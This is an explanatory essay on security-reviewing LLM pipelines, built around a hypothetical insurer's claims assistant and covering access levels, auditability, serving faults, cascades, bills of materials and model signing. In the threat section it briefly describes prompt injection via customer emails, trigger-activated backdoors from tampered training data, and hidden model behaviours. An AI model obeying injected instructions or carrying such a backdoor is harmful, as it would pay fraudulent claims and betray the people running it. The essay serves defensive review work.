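# Security review of LLM systems: auditing the pipeline and the limits of auditing the model

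## What an LLM pipeline contains and what a security review decides

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on a very large body of writing and turns input text into output text. Companies build LLMs into products that answer customers, search documents and operate other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A system's pipeline is all the stages a request passes through, including the model.

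A security review decides whether an organisation may use a system, under which conditions and with which known risks. For most of an LLM pipeline this is familiar work, because programmers wrote the code around the model and a reviewer can read it and compare it with what it ought to do. The model's responses result from training rather than from a programmer writing them. What a model does across inputs as a result of training is usually called learned behaviour. The reviewer has to deal with both written code and learned behaviour in the same system, often in the same transaction.

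### The claims assistant

Suppose a European insurer runs a claims assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day. The assistant reads customers' emails, calls a hosted model (one that another company runs on its own computers and rents out over the internet) and can pay claims of up to 500 euros without an employee's approval. If every request in a day led to the largest payment, the insurer would lose 5 million euros. This upper bound is wildly unrealistic, but it is useful to record at the top of the review file.

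Real insurers already use systems close to this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Seven software agents check coverage, weather, signs of fraud and the amount in less than five minutes, and then a human decides on payment. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance were processed fully automatically in 2025.

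Suppose a customer of the invented insurer emails to say that a leaking washing machine ruined a rug, and asks for 240 euros. The email reaches the mail server, and ordinary code strips the formatting, finds the customer's record and passes the text on. The pipeline then uses a template to build the prompt, which is the full text the model will receive. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes a small document assistant whose template holds a system message with the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and a place for the user's words. The claims assistant uses the same kind of template and puts the email where the user's words would go. When the prompt leaves the insurer, the insurer's instructions and the customer's email are in a single run of text.

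The prompt also needs text from the customer's policy. A retriever converts the request into a list of numbers, searches an index for passages whose numbers are close to the request's, and adds the best matches to the prompt. For the request about the rug, it finds the clause on water damage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using systems, treats retrieval as a standard part of the design.

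The hosted model then returns its output one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The output may be a reply to the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to run one of the tools, which can look up a claim, pay an amount or pass the case to an employee. The model does not move money itself; the insurer's code parses the request, and a filter checks that the format is right, the policy number belongs to the sender and the amount is within 500 euros. If a payment request passes these checks, the payment tool makes the transfer, and the pipeline adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final reply, so one email can lead to several model calls.

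Each step also writes a log entry. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes logging the raw user input, the retrieved passages with a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes), the tools' outputs, and the position of outside text in the final prompt. The insurer Allianz and the AI developer Anthropic are also building systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources, according to eWEEK's *Allianz Allies With Anthropic For AI-Fueled Insurance*.

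*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the pipeline more coarsely, into user interface, prompt engineering, model and output, and recommends evaluating all four parts, including how they affect one another. For instance, in the rug example, a filter that checks only the amount passes a fraudulent claim for 240 euros, and a retriever that fetches the wrong clause can cause a wrong payment even if the model works well.

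### How the model computes its answer

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A customer-support agent has received the words "refund order please", and the model must produce the next token. There are only four candidates, each standing for an action.

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same across requests. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with each input. For "refund order please", the toy model's final activations are 1.0 and 0.5. Each candidate token has its own weights, and its score is the sum of each weight times the matching activation, plus a constant. The token for looking up the order has weights 2.0 and 1.0 and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The token for escalating the case has weights 1.0 and 0.5 and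 a constant of 0.1, so its score is 1.35.

A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top candidate, and a high one spreads it out.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
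| escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software can either take the top candidate every time or sample, which means using a pseudo-random number to pick a token in proportion to its probability. If all 10,000 of the insurer's daily requests produced exactly these scores, sampling at T = 1 would deny about 190 of them, and sampling at T = 0.5 would deny about eight, even though the cases did not differ. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same weights, prompt, settings, random seed and numerical conditions reproduce the same output. A customer of a hosted model controls only some of these factors.

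After the software picks a token, it appends the token to the prompt and runs the computation again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations, so no one can test them all.

Training finds the weights by running the same computation on text whose continuation is known. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the loss, which training minimises, as the sum of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the toy's training text continued with "escalate the case". The model gave that token a probability of 20.2%, for a loss of 1.60. Raising the first of the token's two weights from 1.0 to 1.5 increases its score to 1.85 and its probability to 29.4%, which reduces the loss to 1.22. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026),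 a guide for researchers, describes how training then continues from the correct token, whatever the model would have picked. A training run adjusts all the weights together in this way, over a corpus that Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. In later stages, developers adjust the weights again by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

A real model has many layers, each with thousands of activations per token, and each position can draw on every earlier position in the text. The final activations can therefore depend on the whole prompt, including both the insurer's instructions and the customer's email. A reviewer who opened the file of weights would find a vast quantity of numbers like 2.0 and 0.5, but no written rule about refunds.

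### What the decision is

The US government formalises the decision that ends a review. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a senior official's decision to authorise a system's operation and explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of controls. At the insurer, an executive would rely on the reviewer's evidence to sign a similar decision, allowing the assistant to pay claims of up to 500 euros under specified checks and accepting on the company's behalf that some fraudulent emails will succeed.

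A capability evaluation is narrower and measures what a model can do, such as how often it applies a policy clause correctly on a set of test cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Even a perfect score would not show what happens when somebody tries to make the assistant fail, which is the security reviewer's main concern.

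A compliance audit compares an organisation with a standard or with its own statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside examination of the leading AI developers, defines an audit in roughly those terms and uses "evaluation" for measuring and "verification" for confirming a specific claim. An insurer could hold every document that a standard requires and still run an assistant that pays out on forged receipts. A security review can draw on audits and evaluations, but neither is enough to decide its outcome. Many writers also call a set of tests on a model an audit, so readers can infer little about the work from a document's label.

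*Frontier AI Auditing* covers companies that develop models, not those that only deploy them, such as the insurer. But it claims that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the upstream model. If that is right, part of the insurer's evidence has to come from its supplier, however careful its own review is.

### What a reviewer can see

With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer can also read and alter the weights and activations. Both terms come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) added outside-the-box access, which covers what surrounds the model: documents, source code, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results and technical help from its staff. They also describe intermediate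 levels of access, such as a service that reveals token probabilities, or one that lets an auditor run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights.

The techniques reviewers can use depend on their access. Black-box access is enough for test questions and hand-written attacks. Reviewers need white-box access, or something close to it, to study activations or run attacks that use gradients (calculations of how the output responds to small changes). They also need it for fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out abilities ordinary questions miss. Neither kind of access lets them inspect the training data, which requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

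Papers differ on what white-box access includes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code, but typically not the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the training data too. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of "white-box access" in an assessment without a list of what the assessors saw.

The insurer's reviewer has black-box access to the hosted model and outside-the-box access to everything the insurer built, including the template, the index and the logs, as well as to the people who run them. The reviewer learns only what the supplier publishes or agrees to disclose about the model's training.

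*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited, and that the results are bound to match the system's behaviour in practice. This seems right for the inputs that the tester tried, provided the supplier keeps serving the same version. Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers choose by rule of thumb, and such tests have proved unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss. They add that a black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. The insurer can test its own filter alone, but not one that the supplier runs.

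Tlaie and Farrell (2025) are harsher in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, where they liken most black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. I think this comparison underrates black-box evaluation.

A tester can send 2,000 hostile emails and count the wrongful payments without relying on the model's own statements. However, a count of zero covers only the kinds of attack the tester thought of.

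### Where harm can come from

Suppose the assistant pays 480 euros to someone who had no valid claim. Every possible cause would produce the same bank statement, but the reviewer needs different evidence for each.

An outside attacker may send an email that begins with a plausible complaint and later includes an instruction for the assistant to approve the claim. This is prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that the model receives as input and follows as an instruction. Ordinary fraud with a forged receipt is also an outside attack, even though it involves no trick aimed at the model.

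The trouble may also have started at a supplier. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides the life of an LLM system into 32 stages across four layers (data, model, distribution and application), and each stage faces different threats. With a hosted model, many of these stages take place outside the insurer's organisation. Someone who tampered with the training data could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, perhaps an odd phrase in a claim. User feedback can also return to the training data, so hostile feedback on today's system can affect a later model.

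The insurer's own staff, who operate the system, are another source of risk. An engineer might raise a limit for a test and forget to lower it, or a clerk might edit a policy passage in the index so that a friend's claim goes through. Tlaie and Farrell list insider threats and weak processes alongside cyberattacks as risks to the security of model evaluations, and the same risks apply to a claims department. A dishonest employee with the right permissions can also alter the log.

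Finally, the payment may come from the model's own behaviour, without an attacker or tampering. The model may have misapplied the water-damage clause or added a detail that was not in the email, or the sampling step may have selected an unlikely token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes fabricated information and misleading advice as malfunctions, separate from misuse, and finds that current techniques do not reduce failure rates to the level many high-stakes settings require. A hidden behaviour is harder to find, because it is a tendency that the model does not disclose when asked, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident.

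These causes often combine. An injected instruction leads to a payment only if the model follows it, the filter passes the request and the payment tool accepts the amount. A reviewer who traces the 480 euros may find a hostile email, an altered file or an edit in the index. If the model simply misjudged the claim, the record may contain only an ordinary prompt and a wrong answer.

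## Separating claims about the pipeline from claims about the model

The filter in the claims assistant implements the insurer's written rule that no payment may exceed 500 euros. A reviewer can compare the code with the rule. If a programmer typed 5,000 instead of 500, the code is clearly wrong, because the rule exists separately from it.

The model has no such rule behind it. Even with the toy model, whose weights were all visible, a reader would have to repeat the sum for each new request to learn whether it denies a refund. A developer may publish a description of how the model should behave, but nobody translated that description into weights the way a programmer turns a rule into code. Interpretability tools can recover part of what the activations represent, but not a specification.

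Claims about the pipeline and claims about the model need different evidence, even when they sound alike. "The assistant cannot pay more than 500 euros" is a claim about code. "The assistant does not pay dishonest claims" depends on the model, and the reviewer can support it only with outputs. Code can also be hard to check, since it may be very long or implement a vague rule, but when it goes wrong, the reviewer can at least compare it with the rule it was meant to implement.

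### Five properties of a system that is transparent enough to audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards. The paper distinguishes this from transparency (whether information about the system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand how it works). The insurer could publish all its source code and still be unable to show which policy clause the model received before a payment last March.

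For a security review, "transparent enough to audit" can mean that a system has five properties, each of which a reviewer can test:

1. The inventory of parts is complete. The reviewer compares the list with the programs and network connections of the running system, and finds nothing missing from the list.
2. The reviewer can verify each part's identity. The template, index and code in use match the approved versions, and the supplier offers equivalent evidence for the model.
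3. The pipeline records intermediate data. For any past payment, the reviewer can find the retrieved passages, the full prompt, the model's raw output and the filter's decision.
4. The reviewer can replay a run. The same data and versions give the same result, or at least the same result at every stage except the model.
5. Code outside the model enforces the limits on actions. The reviewer replaces the model with a short script that keeps requesting 10,000 euros, and no money moves.

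Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what an investigator needs after an agent (an LLM system that acts through tools) has done something. Their list is related: a record of the action and its context, enough detail to check it against policy, a chain of responsibility, and protection of the record against tampering. They also prove that if the log format leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied. For example, suppose the insurer forbids payments to a bank account that changed in the past 30 days. If the log does not include the date of the change, an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a payment broke the rule, however many other entries it contains.

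They also argue that inspection before deployment cannot certify what happens in a particular run, so an inventory without records is not enough. They treat enforcement as one of the mechanisms that make an audit possible, but it deserves a separate entry on a security reviewer's list because even a perfect record of a fraudulent payment does not recover the money.

Enforcement outside the model also seems to add little overhead. Aegis, a program by Nian and colleagues, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, against 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model call, and blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, and with one tool call per request, the insurer's staff would have about 120 wrongly stopped calls a day to sort out. We can't infer much from 48 attacks about how Aegis would handle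 an inventive attacker, but the low overhead is encouraging. Many projects lack even basic checks. An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, and 64% of them concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

Identity is the hardest property to establish for a hosted model. A supplier could save money by serving a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that customers have no generally applicable software method for detecting when a determined supplier substitutes a model. Token probabilities reveal even small changes, but only if the supplier discloses them and the customer has a reference copy for comparison. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports somewhat more promising results from tests that use only output text. All of its probes detected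 a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter model, but for smaller models the result depended on the probe. The insurer has no reference copy of its hosted model, so it must rely mostly on the supplier's word or on a signed attestation.

### Who needs to see what

*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating LLMs, argues that transparency is always "for someone" and depends on that person's role and tools. The five properties don't have to be visible to everyone.

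The public, including the insurer's policyholders, needs a short inventory (whose model handles claims and what it can do without an employee) and a statement of the limits on the model's actions. It should not have access to the logs, which contain other people's claims. The insurer, as the model supplier's customer, needs to verify the identity of every part it buys and to be told when one changes. It also needs records, replay and tested limits for the stages it runs itself. An auditor needs all five properties across both companies, probably under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should usually be external, since Verma and colleagues observe that the public does not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

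European rules divide information in a similar way. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies should receive their items without asking, while the authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests them. The public gets a summary of the training content, as the law firm Kennedys explains. But the form documents the model, so an auditor of the claims assistant would still need the insurer's template, index and logs.

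Anyone can download open weights and verify the identity of that one file, and replay is easier for someone who runs the model on their own computers. But open weights don't provide a list of the system's other parts, a record of its intermediate data or limits on its actions. They may also come with less documentation, since AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code's documentation measures exempt free and open-source models that meet certain conditions.

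vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much can go wrong around weights that everyone can see. vLLM is open-source software for running models, and the post describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218.

The post traces the gap to three faults in the code around the model. As a security measure, vLLM discards template settings that the model's files do not explicitly declare, including one that added the marker for the start of the model's reply. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray text. Finally, a strict parser discarded usable tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly unexpected form. After Moonshot updated the template, the number of valid calls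 rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Some of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which is not part of the weights.

Moonshot later tested other companies that host its models and found widespread differences from its own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that users cannot tell a defect in the model from a deviation in the engineering. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has a reason to emphasise their faults, but Simon Willison, an outside programmer, holds a similar view. He says open models come with opaque weights and loose instructions, and doubts that even knowing the quantization level is enough to predict how a hosted copy will perform.

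### Six claims about the claims assistant

The insurer's reviewer might have to assess the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it holds for |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds 500 euros | The code of the filter and the payment tool; a run in which a script takes the model's place and requests larger sums | Any model output |
| Every payment concerns a policy that belongs to the sender | The code of the check; the way the mail server confirms who sent an email | Any model output, if the customer records are right |
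| The log contains every payment | The code on every route to the payment tool; a comparison of the log with bank statements | Any model output |
| The model applies the water-damage clause correctly | Claims that experienced staff have already decided | Only the outputs that staff checked, with an estimate for similar claims |
| The model ignores instructions in customers' emails | Hostile emails of many kinds | Only the outputs from those emails |
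| The model's reasons for refusing a claim agree with the email and the policy | A comparison by staff of the reasons with the files | Only the refusals that staff compared |

The payment limit holds because the filter applies the same comparison to every model output. A reviewer who has read the code and found no way around the filter does not need to know how the model works. There is no such code to check for the water-damage clause, so a thousand correct answers support only a statistical guess about the rest.

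The claim about reasons covers only whether they fit the record. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLM hiring systems, checks whether the written assessments are consistent with the applicant's résumé and the permissions in force. It explicitly does not establish that an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. The insurer's staff could likewise find that every reason fits its file without learning what caused the refusal.

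The reviewer needs claims about the model as well as claims about code, because an assistant that rejected every honest customer would satisfy the top three rows of the table. But the reviewer can often use a claim about code to limit the damage when a claim about the model turns out to be false. For example, nobody can promise that the model will ignore every instruction in an email, but the insurer can lower the automatic limit to 100 euros. This reduces the largest possible loss in a day from 5 million euros to 1 million, assuming one payment per request.

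### Serving faults that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to report that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the software and servers that ran the model, rather than to a quiet switch to a cheaper model, which was an obvious suspicion.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The rate also depended on where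 customers bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers so that they occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer.

The remaining fault involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's chips calculated token probabilities at two levels of numerical precision, which sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, causing that token to be dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Whether this bug appeared depended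 on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

The toy model shows why this would look like a change in the model. If the serving software drops the top candidate at T = 1, the other three split its probability in proportion to their own, and the chance of a denial rises from 1.9% to 5.3%. Over 10,000 identical requests, this would mean about 530 denials instead of 190, even though the weights are unchanged. A customer who counted the denials would reasonably report that the model had become harsher.

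Anthropic's checks missed the problem for weeks. The company says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Replaying the conversations was also unreliable, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

This is Anthropic's account of its own failure, and outsiders cannot check its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. The detail about the compiler makes the explanation of that fault fairly convincing. It also admits that it could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

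If the insurer had been using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic, around 80 of its daily requests would have gone to the wrong servers at a rate of 0.8%. A reviewer who tested the assistant in July would have approved a system that behaved differently in August under the same model name. The bad answers alone would justify the claim that the system had become worse. To attribute the decline to the model, the reviewer would also need evidence that the serving software had not changed, and only the supplier could provide that.

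### When sound parts make an unsound system

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that checking each part of a system separately and adding up the results does not work, though the distinction between pipeline and model could encourage a reviewer to do this. They define a cascade as the process in which each component's output changes what the next one does, so that effects accumulate along the chain.

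Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The model receives a crisis plan and bases its reply on it, and the system files a formal report. A remark about a stressful day has become an official case, even though every component may have passed its own tests.

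Neumann and Singh give three reasons why such effects are hard to audit. Components can influence each other through loops and repeated calls, so an investigator may be unable to attribute a result to any one of them. Each company sees only the parts it manages. The chain can also change from one request to the next, especially when an agent chooses its own tools. They argue that model audits miss these effects because they test the model outside its deployment, while application audits may detect a bad result without showing how it arose. Opening the weights does not help much if the software around them stays closed.

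Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often cascades happen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a real case. Users had again complained that the model had got worse, this time in the company's programming tool. The company had meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic places the bug at the intersection of the tool's context management, the API and the model's extended reasoning. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause.

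Customers' own records can help here. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found a shift from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, but it describes similar symptoms.

A cascade could occur in the claims assistant without any model error. Suppose the model requests a payment of "1.200" euros. The filter uses the English convention, reads this as one euro and twenty cents, and lets it through. The payment tool uses the German convention and pays 1,200 euros, which exceeds the insurer's 500-euro limit even though each part meets its own specification.

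The same limit has a subtler gap. The filter checks one payment at a time, so a hostile email could lead to ten payments of 480 euros each, or 4,800 euros in total, with every check working properly. The insurer's upper bound of 5 million euros a day is correct only if code also limits each request to one payment.

The distinction still holds despite these examples, but they show that the reviewer has to attach a claim to the whole route that it describes. A reviewer who knows only that the filter rejects amounts above 500 knows little about what leaves the bank account. "No more than 500 euros leaves the account for each email" is a claim about the system, and it can still hold for any model output, provided that the reviewer examines every route to the payment tool and the same code checks and pays the same number. This kind of review cannot support a claim that the assistant pays only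 honest customers, because that claim depends on the model at every step.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as an open research problem. It finds that current defences rarely compose, so two that each work alone may not work together. It lists formal methods and typed tool interfaces (which would rule out the confusion over "1.200") among promising directions, but describes them as hard to combine with probabilistic models.

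A system-level audit also tests the connections between parts. The insurer's reviewer would send whole claims through the deployed pipeline and compare the amount at each handover, in the email, the model's request, the filter and the bank statement. The reviewer would also change one part at a time, as Anthropic did in April when it removed individual lines from its standing instructions to the model and found that a change meant to shorten the answers had lowered one test score by 3%. *Can AI Judge You?* applies a similar method to hiring by varying the order of candidates, the permissions behind a request and the instructions hidden in application documents. The audit also has to establish who can change each part and whether anyone else would find out.

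Testing cannot cover every combination of parts. Ten parts with two versions each give 1,024 possible systems, so the reviewer can realistically test only the one the insurer runs and perhaps a few similar ones. When the insurer edits a template or the supplier updates its serving software, the parts around the change need testing again, which the insurer can arrange only if it knows about the change.

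## Checking where the model and its components came from

The insurer can notice that a part has changed only if it knows which parts it approved. To keep track of this, software companies list the components, identify each one with a hash and a signature, check signed statements about how it was made, and accept it only if those statements pass the check.

The steps work best on files the insurer holds. Suppose it has downloaded the small model that its retriever uses to turn text into numbers, and a compressed open-weight LLM to use when the supplier's service is down. This LLM can draft replies but cannot pay claims.

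### Listing the parts

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions, licences and dependencies. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI systems with seven groups of entries. One group describes the list itself, including who wrote it and with which tool. The other six cover the system as a whole, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, the security measures and the performance figures. A model's entry should give its producer, version, licence, hash and lineage, meaning any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned to make it or whose outputs the producer trained it on (distillation). A dataset's entry should give its origin and, for synthetic data, the method that created it.

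The insurer's list might begin like this:

| Component | What the insurer can record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Supplier, model name, version name | Hash of the weights, most of the training data |
| Retriever's model | Hash of every file, publisher, licence | Most of the training data |
| Backup LLM | Hash of the compressed file | Whether it matches the original weights |
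| Prompt template and filter | Hash, author and date of each change | Nothing important |
| Policy index | Hash of each passage, version of the retriever's model | Nothing important |

The G7 guidance says to mark a file's hash as unknown if whoever compiles the component list has no access to the file. The reviewer should do this for the hosted model, because the supplier can later change the software without changing its version name.

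The working group also considered an entry for how much a system may decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. A complete list could therefore omit that the assistant pays up to 500 euros without involving an employee, which is probably the first thing a security reviewer would want to know.

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the guidance is voluntary, though it overlaps with the documents that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. US law does require SBOMs for some medical devices. But in January 2026 the US budget office withdrew the rule that made federal agencies collect security self-attestations from software suppliers. For now, the insurer will mostly have to ask for a supplier's list in the contract, and the list may still be vague.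 In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Allan Friedman, who led the US government's SBOM work until July 2025, calls many of the clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations.

These lists can be far from complete for public models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public model library. Their tool scores each list out of 100 by taking a weighted sum of the share of fields present in each of five categories, then subtracting a penalty if important fields are missing. The mean score was 54.31.

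The category averages are more informative than the total. Required fields scored 100%, but these include the list's serial number and format version, which the tool can fill in without any information about the model. Fields from the model card (the publisher's description of the model) averaged 19.51%. About 39% of the lists named a training dataset. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any real content. The category averages add up to about 57 points before penalties, which suggests nearly every list lost 5% for missing five or more important fields.

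The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so a publisher who invents a dataset name scores higher than one who leaves the field blank.

Two formats dominate, and one of them, CycloneDX, is already an international standard. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) is the standard's second edition. The CycloneDX project, part of the security foundation OWASP, published the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) in March. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* announces version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. That version will record both what an agent has done and what it is allowed to do, including which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. This would fill the gap the G7 left on autonomy.

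The other format is SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. Version 3.0 is a draft international standard, according to ISO (2026). In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1, for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updates to its AI and dataset sections. SPDX's *News & Announcements* showed no final version on 9 September. The insurer can use either format today, but will probably have to convert its files within a year or two.

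### Hashing and signing the files

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical.

A hash does not identify the publisher, though. An attacker who replaces a model on a download page can replace the hash printed beside it too. Signing deals with this:

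1. The publisher hashes every file in the release and writes the file paths and hashes into a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
2. The publisher uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature over the manifest.
3. The insurer hashes the files it received and compares them with the manifest.
4. The insurer checks the signature with the matching public key, and confirms that the key belongs to the publisher it expected.

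People tend to skip the end of the last step. A valid signature from an unknown key shows only that somebody signed the file.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids using private keys that last for years, since these can leak. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job proves its identity through an ordinary login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. If a dishonest employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log.

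OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, announced a common specification for signing models in June, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. It covers models of any format and size, and publishers can sign with Sigstore or their own keys. Despite this backing, the October release notes for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still mark the software as alpha.

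Publishers have been quicker to sign models than users have been to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that checking the signature when a server loads a model is still manual. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used program for running models on many servers. In its usual set-up, KServe downloads the weights after all the security checks on the server's configuration have finished, so a tampered file would go straight into use.

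He proposes checking the files by hashing them as they download, which added less than 0.1% to delivery time in his measurements. Reading the whole file again afterwards added up to 53%. Another program on the same server could still alter the weights after the check, and restarting only the main program does not repeat the check.

The signature also has to cover the model's templates and settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through them when the publisher signs only the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use stops the attack. The trouble with Kimi K2 on vLLM also showed why templates need this protection.

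### The compressed copy that people actually run

The origin of the insurer's backup LLM is harder to check, because its developer signed the original weights but the insurer runs a quantized copy that somebody else made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for such copies, to see whether an outsider could reproduce each file bit for bit from the recorded information. The source materials were available for 148 repositories, but none of the 198 recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), so the score under the paper's protocol was zero.

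The environment matters because programs can round the same calculation differently. To calculate a × b + c, one program may round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while another rounds only at the end. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale that the quantizer picks for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. The published information alone was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. With the right rounding setting and, for some models, the missing recipe for each group of weights, they reproduced seven of the eight files on ordinary x86 processors and five on ARM processors. They also found a compiler setting, which publishers could adopt now, that gave the same output on every platform they tested and increased a standard measure of prediction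 error by only 0.06%.

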